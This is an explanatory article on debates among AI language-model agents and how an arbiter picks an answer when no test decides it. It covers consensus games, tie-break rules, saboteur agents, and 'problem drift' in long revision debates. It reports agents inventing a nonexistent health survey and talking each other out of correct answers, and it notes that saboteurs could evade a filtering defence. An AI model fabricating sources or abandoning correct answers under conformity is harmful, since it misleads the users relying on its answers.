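# Arbitration in debates between AI agents when no test can settle the answer

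## How AI agents debate and what a test for correctness does

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting one answer from several AI systems. The systems are language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that respond to text with text. A language model becomes an *agent* when a developer gives it a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as web search, and lets it act over several steps. In a *debate*, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and may revise their own. Researchers have tried this on arithmetic, exam questions, translations, forecasts and moral disputes, mostly hoping that one agent will catch another's mistakes.

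Agents often still disagree when a debate ends. An *arbiter*, which can be a voting rule, a program, another model or a person, must then choose the final answer. This is easy when some procedure can show which answer is right. Many questions have no such procedure, so the arbiter has to choose on some other basis.

### One debate from start to finish

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two copies of the same model separately work out how many gems are in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy fails to solve the problem with algebra, starts trying out numbers and answers 225. The other calculates that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and answers 595.

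A program then pastes each agent's answer into the other's instructions and asks for an updated response. The second agent stays at 595. The first now has the rubies right but miscounts the emeralds, and moves to 560. The program repeats the exchange, and this time both agents answer 595, which is correct. Each pass in which every agent speaks once is a *round*, so this debate took three. (Some researchers start counting only after the opening answers, which makes "two rounds" mean different things in different papers.)

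Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the same procedure as a formula. Let $q$ be the question, $l_i$ the model behind agent $i$, and $g_i^t$ that agent's response in round $t$. The opening response depends on the question alone. After that,

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P(q,\; o_i^t,\; g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

where $o_i^t$ is the set of the other agents' responses from the previous round and $P$ is the prompt that puts the pieces together. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its response with some randomness. This is why copies of one model can disagree in the first place.

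A designer must also choose when to stop the debate and how to turn the last round into a single answer. The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, and most of the experiments by Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds. A designer can also stop the debate at *consensus*, when all agents give the same answer. A debate that reaches its round limit without consensus has *stalled*. To get a single answer from the last round, Wynn and colleagues take the one that most agents give.

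In the formula, every agent responds to the *previous* round, so all of them revise at once without seeing what the others are writing. In this simultaneous exchange, two agents can each adopt the other's answer and end the round as far apart as they began. In turn-by-turn exchange, each agent sees everything said so far, including what the last speaker just added. This prevents such swaps, but the designer has to decide who goes first.

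Some debates mix the two. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which each player is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. Each agent first independently assigned every player a role. The agents then took turns arguing about one player at a time, and after each discussion every agent could change the role it had assigned that player. A final majority vote decided each player's role, and a supervisor model broke ties.

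### Two origins

The idea of AI debate came out of a worry about supervision. In 2018 three researchers at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, asked how people could train AI systems to do work too complicated for people to judge directly. Their proposal was a game:

1. Two agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
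4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would miss the passport problem, and one who stopped a step later would miss its solution. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never sees every consideration for and against each place. The hope is that two strong opponents will pick the line that matters.

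That hope rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Their best example is the board game Go. A beginner can't tell which of two expert moves is better, but can let two strong programs play the game out and judge by the final score, which is set by the rules of Go.

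Irving and colleagues also offer an argument from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. If the human judge is replaced by a fast program that can only check a proposed answer directly, the program can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. It can handle more if two perfect debaters argue in front of it. In a debate of two statements, the first debater wins if it can make a statement $x$ that the judge will favor whatever reply $y$ the opponent gives. With enough of these alternating statements, the same program can judge correctly on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in that class. They call this an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and people aren't fast programs.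 Their one experiment was much simpler. Two agents showed a judge a few pixels of a handwritten digit, each arguing for a different reading. With six pixels, the accuracy of the judge, a small image classifier, rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The second origin dates from 2023 and had a more practical aim. Du and colleagues wanted better answers from existing models, and had the models debate without an outside judge. With a 2023 version of ChatGPT, accuracy on 100 grade-school math problems rose from 77% for a single agent to 85% after debate. In the same month, Liang and colleagues (2023) published *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They had noticed that when a model reviews an answer it has settled on, it mostly produces the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. So they instructed one debater to disagree with the other, had them speak in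 a fixed order, and let a further model decide when the debate was over and which answer to keep.

This difference in purpose affects how a debate ends. In the 2018 game, a judge picks a winner, so the agents never need to agree. Agreement is the goal in the version by Du and colleagues, and nothing outside the group stops the agents from agreeing on something false.

### What a test does

A *test for correctness* is a procedure that decides whether an answer is right without relying on anyone's opinion of it. A recent example comes from mathematics. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced results that included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is roughly that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. According to InternetUA's *Зламав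 гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI's models produced the final proof on October 18, and a version in Lean followed the next day.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean contains the exact statement and every step that leads to it, and a small program checks each step against the rules of logic. If one step fails, the whole proof fails. Suppose ten agents are debating whether a proof has a gap, and nine vote that it does. If Lean then accepts the proof, the nine are wrong, regardless of their number or how well they argued, and the agents don't need a judge.

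Human error is still possible at one step, because someone has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. This is far less work than checking the proofs, but it takes reading and judgment. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines an earlier OpenAI release, from October 6, which covered 372 open problems and included complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

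A question can lack a test simply because no one has built one. For example, people have to judge a proof that has no formal version. When OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, it noted that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review."

### Four kinds of question

It helps to sort questions by what could settle them.

Some questions are *checkable now*. These include formal proofs and much of programming, where people can run the code and see what it does. Exam questions and logic puzzles are slightly different because the researcher has an answer key and can grade the debate afterwards, but the agents and the arbiter work without it. Most experiments on arbiters use questions like these and measure how often the arbiter picks the answer that matches the key.

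Forecasts can only be checked later. In June, everyone will know whether a parliament has passed a certain bill by the June deadline, but people want the forecast in January, so the arbiter has to choose between a 30% and a 70% estimate without knowing the outcome. Even the outcome is weak evidence about a single estimate, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Judging whose forecasts are better takes a long run of them.

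Summaries and translations fall under a third heading, *scored by an imperfect measure*. A program can score a translation by comparing it with one that a person wrote earlier. Liang and colleagues used such programs to score translations of Chinese sentences that are easy to mistranslate. One sentence literally reads "eat up an enemy division", and the reference translation is "Destroy a division of the enemy." The agents' debate produced "Eliminate an enemy division", which is correct and reads well but shares only some of its words with the reference. On 200 sentences with an ambiguous word, a widely used scoring program called COMET gave GPT-4 working alone and a debate among weaker GPT-3.5 agents the same score, 82.0. Professional translators, grading from 1 to 5, gave GPT-4 3.41 and the debate 3.78. The difference lay in a word or two per sentence, which was what the test was meant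 to examine, but COMET's scores did not reflect it.

The last kind of question has *no agreed right answer*, such as who is to blame when two flatmates fall out over an unpaid bill. Researchers can ask a thousand people and compare the agents' verdict with theirs. This measures how well the agents match those people, but not whether the verdict is right, and thoughtful people disagree about what would even count as an answer to that.

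It is hard to write a rule that a program could use to judge summaries and moral verdicts, for two reasons. First, the aims often conflict. A summary should be short but complete, and a vacation should be warm, cheap and possible with the passport one has. The rule would have to set in advance how much of one aim to give up for another, and most people couldn't say how much they would give up themselves. Second, some considerations come up only after somebody objects, as in the vacation debate.

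The second reason is that a good answer can take many forms. For example, Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of 524 computer scientists. They graded each biography by asking ChatGPT whether it was consistent with a list of facts from Wikipedia, but they couldn't use the list to check any other claims the biography made. They also couldn't run a majority vote as a comparison, because no two biographies were alike enough to count as the same answer.

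An arbiter therefore needs a *criterion*, a standard for preferring one answer to another. The criterion may be a test, accuracy against a list, or something as loose as "the more helpful one".

### Agreement, correctness and consistency

Three questions about a debate are easy to confuse: whether the agents agree, whether the answer is right, and whether the arbiter would decide the same way again.

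Either of the first two can occur without the other. In another example from Du and colleagues, a woman downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. At 40%, a forced restart takes 20 minutes, and she then has to start the download over. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. Both were wrong, so an arbiter choosing between them would have been wrong too, however good its judgment. The disagreement was still useful, because ChatGPT changed its answer to 160, which is correct, after reading Bard's.

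Agents can agree on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues found that debates usually ended in a single answer, which was sometimes false but which the models still confidently affirmed. Wynn and colleagues saw agents switch from right answers to wrong ones after reading the others' responses. One suspected cause is *conformity*, an agent's tendency to adopt an answer because others hold it. There was a hint of this in the 2023 experiments. When Du and colleagues worded the prompts so that agents gave more weight to their own solutions, the debates took longer to converge and the final answers were better.

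A consistency check tests the arbiter by showing it the same two answers in both orders. If the arbiter picks the first answer shown both times, the order has decided the outcome. Wu and colleagues list this preference for a position among the known biases of language models that act as judges. The check needs no answer key, which makes it valuable for moral verdicts and summaries, but passing it proves little, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would also pass.

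Researchers can measure agreement and consistency on any question, but they can measure correctness only where a test or an answer key exists, which is why so much of the evidence about arbiters comes from puzzles and exams. Wu and colleagues note that each of their knights and knaves puzzles has one unambiguous solution, whereas a summarization task often has several valid ones, which makes its results noisier and harder to interpret.

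## Agents asked only to agree on a number

Agents can stall over a moral verdict because they hold different views of it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), from ETH Zurich, tested whether agents can agree when they have no views on the answer. Each agent received a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of these starting numbers. No number was better than any other, and no agent gained anything from having its own number chosen. The agents still failed to agree more often than not.

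### The game and its results

In each round, every agent first reads a short summary of the previous round and proposes a number, with a reason that the others can read. All agents do this at the same time. Each agent then looks at the new proposals and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

Let $v_i^t$ be the number that agent $i$ proposes in round $t$, and $v_i^0$ its starting number. A group of $N$ agents that stops in round $t$ has reached *valid consensus* if

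$$v_1^t = v_2^t = \dots = v_N^t \quad\text{and}\quad v_1^t \in \{v_1^0, \dots, v_N^0\}.$$

The agents win a game if they all hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. Without the second condition, they could win every game by always answering 0.

The group can fail in two ways. It can run out of rounds before enough agents vote to stop, which computer scientists call a loss of *liveness*. Or it can stop on an invalid result, either because some agents still hold different numbers or because they have all moved to a number that nobody started with, such as the average. The vote only decides when to stop. In a group of 16, 11 votes end the game even if the other five agents hold other numbers. The game has no arbiter to choose a number if the agents don't converge by themselves.

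Berdoz and colleagues ran the game 600 times with honest agents only. The agents reached valid consensus in 41.6% of runs, and most failures were stalls. The choice of model made the largest difference. Groups built on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for groups built on the smaller Qwen3-8B.

Larger groups did worse, with 46.6% success for four agents and 33.3% for sixteen. Some decline is expected, because a single disagreeing agent makes the whole group fail. If each agent independently chose the common number 95% of the time, four agents would all match in 81% of games and sixteen in only 44%. The measured decline may be smaller because real agents read each other's proposals and so aren't independent.

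The instructions also affected the results. In some runs, Berdoz and colleagues warned the agents that the group might contain saboteurs, although it never did. When they replaced the warning with a statement that everyone in the game was honest and the advice "trust them!", Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4%, and its groups converged in about half the time. Some of that gain may have come from the added reassurance rather than from removing the warning.

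Real saboteurs did far more damage. Adding one to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents made valid consensus collapse. Most games ran out of time, and the saboteur rarely got the group to finish on an invalid result. It couldn't block the stop vote by itself, since six of the nine votes are enough.

### Why willing agents stall

When agents exchange proposals simultaneously, they can keep swapping numbers without end. Suppose two agents hold 12 and 40, and each adopts the other's last proposal to help the group agree. They then hold 40 and 12, and they will swap again every round if both keep doing this.

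| Round | Each adopts the other's last number | Both adopt the lower number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 40 | 12 and 40 |
| 2 | 40 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| 3 | 12 and 40 | 12 and 12 |

The left-hand pair can go on like this until the round limit. The right-hand pair follows a fixed tie-break, "take the lowest number proposed", and finishes in the second round. The rule works for any number of honest agents, provided they all follow it and see the same list of proposals. The result is valid because the lowest opening proposal is one of the agents' starting numbers.

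In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 agents play an earlier version of the game and saw pairs trade numbers round after round. Groups of ten accommodating agents usually agreed, because each moved to where most of the others were. But following the majority doesn't help an evenly split group. If two agents hold 12, two hold 40, and each looks only at the other three, each sees a majority for the number it doesn't hold, and all four switch.

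The agents in the 2023 game most often moved to the average of all the numbers. If the numbers are 12 and 40, the average is 26, which settles the dispute because Chen and colleagues accepted any common number. Under Berdoz and colleagues' rules, 26 would be invalid. That rules out the most natural compromise, so one agent has to give way completely.

A little randomness would normally solve this. If two agents each switch independently with probability $p$, they agree at the end of the round only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. If each flips a coin ($p = 0.5$), the chance is 50% per round, and only about 3% of pairs would still disagree after five rounds. If both are very accommodating ($p = 0.99$), the chance falls to 2% per round, and more than a third of pairs would still disagree after 50 rounds.

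Copies of one model tend to fall at the bad end of that range because they respond alike to similar situations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a shared programming project at the same time, 18 of which gave their branch of the code the same name. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had copies of a model play one-shot games without communicating. The copies tended to do well in games that rewarded both players for choosing the same action. But in games that rewarded them for choosing different actions, several small models came close to the worst possible outcome, since the copies had no basis for acting differently from each other. Two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better.

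Agents that start from different numbers have to end on the same one, but they also have to act differently to get there, because one must change its number while the other keeps its own. If both switch to the other's number, they have only swapped and still disagree. Berdoz and colleagues don't count how many of their stalls were swaps, and some may have had other causes, such as agents that matched but kept voting to continue.

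### Filtering what the agents see

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) respond to the Zurich result by filtering the agents' input without changing the agents. Before an agent sees the latest proposals, a simple program sorts them and deletes the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest. If the proposals are 3, 11, 12, 14 and 49 and $f$ is 1, the agent sees only 11, 12 and 14.

The method comes from research on networks of unreliable computers. A classic theorem holds that if every participant can talk to every other, exact agreement is achievable with $B$ saboteurs among $N$ participants if and only if

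$$N \geq 3B + 1.$$

Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents, so agreement should be possible with up to seven saboteurs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but agents may not find it on their own. Without the filter, groups built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B often failed with only two saboteurs, but with it they agreed in close to 100% of runs.

The filter also helped when there were no saboteurs. In ten such runs, agreement rose from 60% to 100% when the program deleted the six lowest and six highest proposals. Each agent then saw only a few numbers from the middle of the list, so there was little left to disagree about. Adding rounds helped less. In another set of runs without saboteurs or a filter, agreement rose from 70% with 10 rounds to 90% with 30. In debates over summaries, extra rounds can reduce quality.

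This version of the game was easier in one respect, because any common number counted as success. The saboteurs were also easy to filter out, because they were told to push toward the ends of the range, and the program deletes the numbers there. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could avoid the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The filter added little in a network where agents heard from only some of the others, since the agents mostly agreed without it.

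For questions without a test, the larger obstacle is that the filter works only on answers that can be ranked from lowest to highest. It could handle probability forecasts, but not summaries or verdicts about who is to blame, which have no such order. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans and other structured decisions to future work.

### Fixed rules and random draws

A fixed tie-break can use any order that everyone knows, not just a numerical one. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each agent needs two forks to eat. If they all grab the fork on their left at once, everyone holds one fork and nobody can eat.

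With no way to communicate, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of games and agents built on GPT-5.2 in 25%. A program that chose its moves at random got stuck in 13%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then instructed even-numbered Gemini agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to reach for the left, and the agents didn't get stuck in any of 20 games. Three rounds of discussion before each move worked equally well, but a single round barely helped, and the agents still got stuck in 87% of games. Gemini agents also stopped getting stuck when they took turns, but Claude Opus 4.5 agents got stuck in 60% of turn-by-turn games, largely because they kept choosing to wait.

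A fixed rule ends the dispute regardless of the merits of each option. This does no harm when the options are equally good, as in the number game, but otherwise the rule can pick a bad one. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, measured the resulting loss in performance with simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both choose G. A rule that favors the lower-numbered robot sends robot 2 to H, and the team needs 8 steps. If robot 2 gets G, the team needs 5.

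Sinishaw and colleagues replaced the rule with a short procedure:

1. Each robot in the conflict asks its own copy of the same model which robot should get the goal. The copies see the same distances and don't communicate.
2. If all copies name the same robot, that robot gets the goal.
3. If they don't, they try once more, with the robots listed in reverse order.
4. If they still disagree, a program draws one of the robots at random.

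Over 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time, with Gemma 4 12B the highest at 99.0%. These five needed the random draw in fewer than 1% of conflicts. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed in the first round in 60.6% of conflicts and needed the draw in 16.3%. Most conflicts involved two robots, and two copies that named one at random would agree half the time, so this model did only a little better than chance. With all seven models, teams finished sooner on average than under the lower-number rule, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps.

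This doesn't contradict the Zurich result, because the robots had a table of distances that gave every copy the same reason to prefer one option. The number game provides no such shared criterion, since the starting numbers are random and none of them stands out.

The random draw always ends the dispute and is fair to the agents. Whether it is good for the user depends on how much the remaining answers differ in quality. The user loses nothing when the draw is between two starting numbers, but if it is between a sound summary and one with a serious error, it would pick the flawed summary half the time.

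### Other models and larger groups

Berdoz and colleagues tested two small models from one family, so their percentages may not apply to stronger ones. An earlier experiment found large differences between models. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to agree on either 0 or 1, with each agent talking only to its neighbors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 69% of runs and Llama 4 Scout in 67%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 85% in these small networks to near zero with 100 agents. In transcripts from the benchmark's tasks, Grötschla and colleagues found that some agents settled on a common strategy too late to carry it out, while others followed their own strategy without telling their neighbors.

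More recent open models have done well in a similar game. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents elect a leader, with no reward for any particular choice. The groups mixed models from three to five families and succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs, typically within eight rounds. Their target was easier than the Zurich agents', since a leader needed only three-quarters of the votes.

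When Del Giudice and colleagues showed the agents which model family each belonged to, agents tended to side with their own family, and the success rate in groups of 12 fell from 99% to 86%. Meaningless color labels split the groups in the same way. In a second game, the agents had to vote each other out one at a time, and each removal required a two-thirds majority. Groups of 25 had to agree on at least 20 removals within 30 rounds. Even without labels, they succeeded in only 8 of 100 runs.

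## Long debates over summaries, translations and paraphrases

Agents that write a text together usually agree within two rounds, whereas agents in the number game fail when they can't settle on an answer. The problems in writing tasks begin when agents keep revising a text they have already accepted. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) ran such debates for seven rounds. In most debates over summaries, translations and paraphrases, the text ended with a lower score than it started with, which they call *problem drift*. The score depends on wording as well as quality, so part of the drop may not reflect a worse text.

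### How the score changes from round to round

Most of the debates had three agents built on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. For every question, the same model generated three expert roles. For a translation, these might be a professional translator, a native English speaker and a native German speaker. In each round, every agent wrote one message saying whether it agreed with the current answer, and proposed a new one if it didn't. The agents then voted, and the winner became the current answer for the next round.

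In three of the ten datasets, the task is to write a one-sentence summary of a news article, a paraphrase, or a translation between German and English. Six contain questions with a fixed set of options, on subjects from algebra to morality. The last, IFEval, contains instructions such as repeating the question before answering it, and a program can check whether they were followed.

Let $s_r$ be the score of the answer after round $r$, from 0 to 1. For the multiple-choice questions and the texts, it comes from comparing the answer with a reference answer that the agents never see. The change in one round is

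$$\text{FOCUS}_r = s_r - s_{r-1}.$$

Adding up the changes over $R$ rounds gives

$$(s_2 - s_1) + (s_3 - s_2) + \dots + (s_R - s_{R-1}) = s_R - s_1,$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last scores matter. A debate drifts if this sum is negative after any round, and it recovers if a later round brings the score back to its opening value or higher.

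Suppose a summary scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.79 in four successive rounds. The changes are −0.02, −0.04 and +0.05, which add up to −0.01. This debate has drifted and hasn't recovered, although its last summary scores almost the same as its first. The definition sets no minimum loss, so 0.01 counts as drift just as 0.40 does.

The formula for drift measures the change in score, not how far the agents wander off the subject. Becker and colleagues also tried a version that compared the agents' messages with the task description. On exam questions, it barely correlated with the change in score (0.024, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Agents can digress and still reach the right answer, and they can make a good answer worse while staying on the subject.

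### Drift by task

The table gives results for seven of the ten datasets. The recovery rate is a share of the drifting debates, and the other columns are shares of all debates.

| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered | Ended higher | Ended lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 88.6% | 19.8% | 26.5% | 69.5% |
| Translation | 76.3% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| Summary | 74.6% | 19.0% | 37.9% | 54.1% |
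| Following instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Filling a gap in a sentence | 14.9% | 39.4% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Algebra | 8.4% | 39.1% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 6.6% | 18.5% | 3.7% | 5.8% |

On the six multiple-choice datasets, between 7% and 16% of debates drifted. Moral questions had the highest recovery rate of all ten datasets, 45.4%.

The percentages for texts and for multiple-choice questions mean different things. Changing one word in a translation usually raises or lowers its score slightly. A multiple-choice answer scores 0 or 1, so drift occurs only when the agents replace a right answer with a wrong one.

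One multiple-choice question quotes a passage from *Jane Eyre* and asks how the housekeeper, Mrs. Fairfax, differs from the narrator. In the first round, all three agents correctly answered that she is more willing to take people at face value. In the next round, an agent playing the "Reluctant Reader" suggested that "more reserved in her observations" might capture the difference better. A second agent agreed that this was more precise, and the wrong answer won the vote. In another debate, an agent cited a 2015 health survey of Chinese schoolchildren that doesn't exist, and the group replaced the correct figure of 19% with the invented 29%.

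On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, such reversals lowered average accuracy from 60.3% after one round to 55.7% after seven. Longer debates also brought little benefit on two other benchmarks. In *L-MAD* (2026), which tested debates on legal questions with the small model Qwen3-8B, accuracy gradually fell as the number of rounds rose from one to five. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy mostly leveled off or fluctuated, because discussion corrected some errors but also overturned some valid arguments. Adding agents helped more than adding rounds.

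### Why agents keep rewording

In every round, Becker and colleagues told each agent to "improve the current solution" and to say whether it agreed. The debate continued even after all the agents agreed, so if they all accepted a translation in the second round, they received the same instruction five more times.

With an algebra problem, an agent that accepts the answer has little left to propose. A sentence can always take another synonym, and no rule says when it is good enough. One debate concerned a German sentence that says it would be arrogant and *überheblich* (overbearing or conceited) to make a certain statement. By the third round the agents had this translation:

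> To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending.

The agent in the translator's role wrote that it saw no need for further refinement. The other two found "statement" too general and proposed "claim" and "assertion", which they considered more formal, and "presumptuous" in place of "arrogant". The existing version survived that round's vote. In the next round, the translator agent took up their objections, the others agreed, and the group adopted a new version:

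> To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending.

The agents treated a possible change to the text as an improvement, although nobody had asked for a more formal sentence.

Eight people who work on language technology read excerpts from 170 drifting debates across the datasets and labeled what had gone wrong, sometimes giving an excerpt several labels. They found a lack of progress in 35% of the excerpts, low-quality feedback in 26%, and a lack of clarity in 25%. Lack of progress covers repetition and circular discussion, while lack of clarity includes overanalysis and insignificant changes. Repetition alone can't lower a score, because the score changes only if the answer does. But Becker and colleagues observed that once a discussion became redundant, agents tended to propose small changes that made the answer worse.

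This diagnosis is rough because only one person labeled each excerpt, so nobody knows how often two readers would have chosen the same labels. In 17% of the excerpts, the reader found none of the listed errors. In some of these, the score may have fallen even though nothing had gone wrong in the discussion.

### How much of the drift comes from the score

Becker and colleagues scored the three text tasks with BERTScore. A language model turns each word of the answer and the reference into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. BERTScore then measures how closely the words in one text match their nearest counterparts in the other. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that this allows for different words with similar meanings, but still requires a reference sentence. A good synonym can still lower the score, though less than a wrong word would.

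In the debate about the German sentence, a change of wording was enough to lower the agents' translation from 56.59 to 0 out of 100 on BLEU, an older score that counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference. The reference translation was "To give such a statement would be arrogant and presumptuous." The agents' earlier version shares seven consecutive words with it and the later one never more than two, although both are understandable translations. BERTScore is much less sensitive to wording, but a small fall in it is enough for a debate to count as drifting.

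Comparisons with human judgment support using BERTScore, but with caution. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) found that BERTScore appeared to be the best single automatic score for translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, while some translations that people considered nearly perfect had failing BLEU scores. The paper advises against trusting any automatic score alone. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found, in a test on Indian languages, that BERTScore was less sensitive than ROUGE to deliberate damage to a text. ROUGE, like BLEU, is based on shared words.

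Most debates would drift even if the agents reworded a text without making it better or worse. Suppose each of the seven rounds produced a new wording whose score varied at random around the same average. A debate would avoid drift only if its first score were the lowest of the seven, which has a probability of 1 in 7, so 86% of debates would drift. With only four different wordings, 75% would. The measured range of 75% to 89% is therefore close to what such rewording would produce.

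Chance doesn't explain the final scores, though. Under the same assumption, the last text would score below the first half the time and above it half the time. Summaries came fairly close to this, with 54% ending lower and 38% higher. Translations ended lower in 70% of debates and higher in only 13%, so something other than chance was lowering their scores.

The lower match with the reference could reflect a real loss of quality. Alternatively, the agents may have started with the most common wording, which a human translator is likely to have chosen too, and then moved toward rarer words. That would lower the match even if the translation remained just as good. People could help separate these explanations by grading the first and last versions without knowing which was which. Becker and colleagues' experts instead labeled errors in the discussions.

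### Revision by newer models

Later experiments with scores that don't use a reference have had mixed results. Most study simpler arrangements than a debate, such as a model revising its own text or a writer paired with a reviewer.

In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had one model translate a sentence from a parliamentary record, a reviewer comment on the translation, and the first model revise it. Seven open models filled both roles, and sometimes a model reviewed its own translation. A scoring program, using only the original sentence and the translation, rated the first drafts 83.46 out of 100 on average and the revisions 82.13. Because it used no reference translation, the drop can't come from moving away from a reference's wording. But the difference is small, and the program is itself a trained model that may be biased.

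The length of the reviewer's comments mattered more. In a smaller set of tests, Liu and colleagues rewrote each comment in a short and a long form, keeping the reviewer's score, main criticism and recommendation the same. Revisions averaged 83.30 with the short form and 80.67 with the long form. When the translator tried again without feedback, its translations improved slightly. Strong translations were at particular risk of over-editing because they had few errors to correct. Over-editing may also happen in a debate, where each agent reads two other agents' detailed reasons for changing a text that may already be good.

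Revision did improve literary translations in Tan, Zhu and colleagues' *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026). They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, in up to four rounds of self-revision. When GPT-5.2 revised its translations a sentence or so at a time, their quality score rose from 90.0 to 92.3 after two rounds and was 92.0 after four. A model assigned the scores by looking for errors, without a reference translation. Human graders also saw improvement, mostly in fluency. In direct comparisons, 98% of their fluency preferences favored the revised version, but their opinions on its faithfulness to the original were much more mixed.

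These gains depended on access to the source text. When Tan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, another of the nine models, to improve its translation without that text, fluency rose but accuracy fell by 3.8 points, even though the instructions told it to preserve the meaning. Tan and colleagues concluded that models tend to shift a translation toward their own usual style, whereas a human editor would find and repair specific errors. That may suit someone who wants a readable novel, but it is riskier for a contract or a medical leaflet.

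A text that one model revises repeatedly can also stabilize without an outside rule. In Wu, Xu and colleagues' *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. With ordinary random sampling, all 50 became nearly stable, after 2.4 revisions on average, though 44% still changed in the tenth revision, usually by very little. A Gemini model also compared the original and final versions of ten abstracts revised with minimal randomness. It chose the final version every time and judged the meaning unchanged.

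GPT-5.5 had no colleagues with assigned roles and no critic to answer, which may be why it settled so quickly. It is also a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-70B. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered.

There is less evidence about newer models in actual debates. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys in groups of two or three. The questions had no correct answers. In 92% to 97% of cases, an agent's last choice was the same as its first. Telling agents to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement they expressed, but rarely changed which option they chose.

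The agents did revise their reasons. In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra objected to two of Inkling's arguments, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. This change would probably have shown up in a score based on wording, but it would not show up in a record of the chosen options. Qian didn't measure whether the explanations became better.

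Becker and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5-mini on 355 MMLU-Pro questions. They report that 59% of the debates ended with a lower score than they began with, and that none stayed right from start to finish. That is implausible for a model of its ability on these questions, and the answers may have been extracted or scored incorrectly. The result is therefore weak evidence that newer models drift more.

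### A detector and a feedback agent

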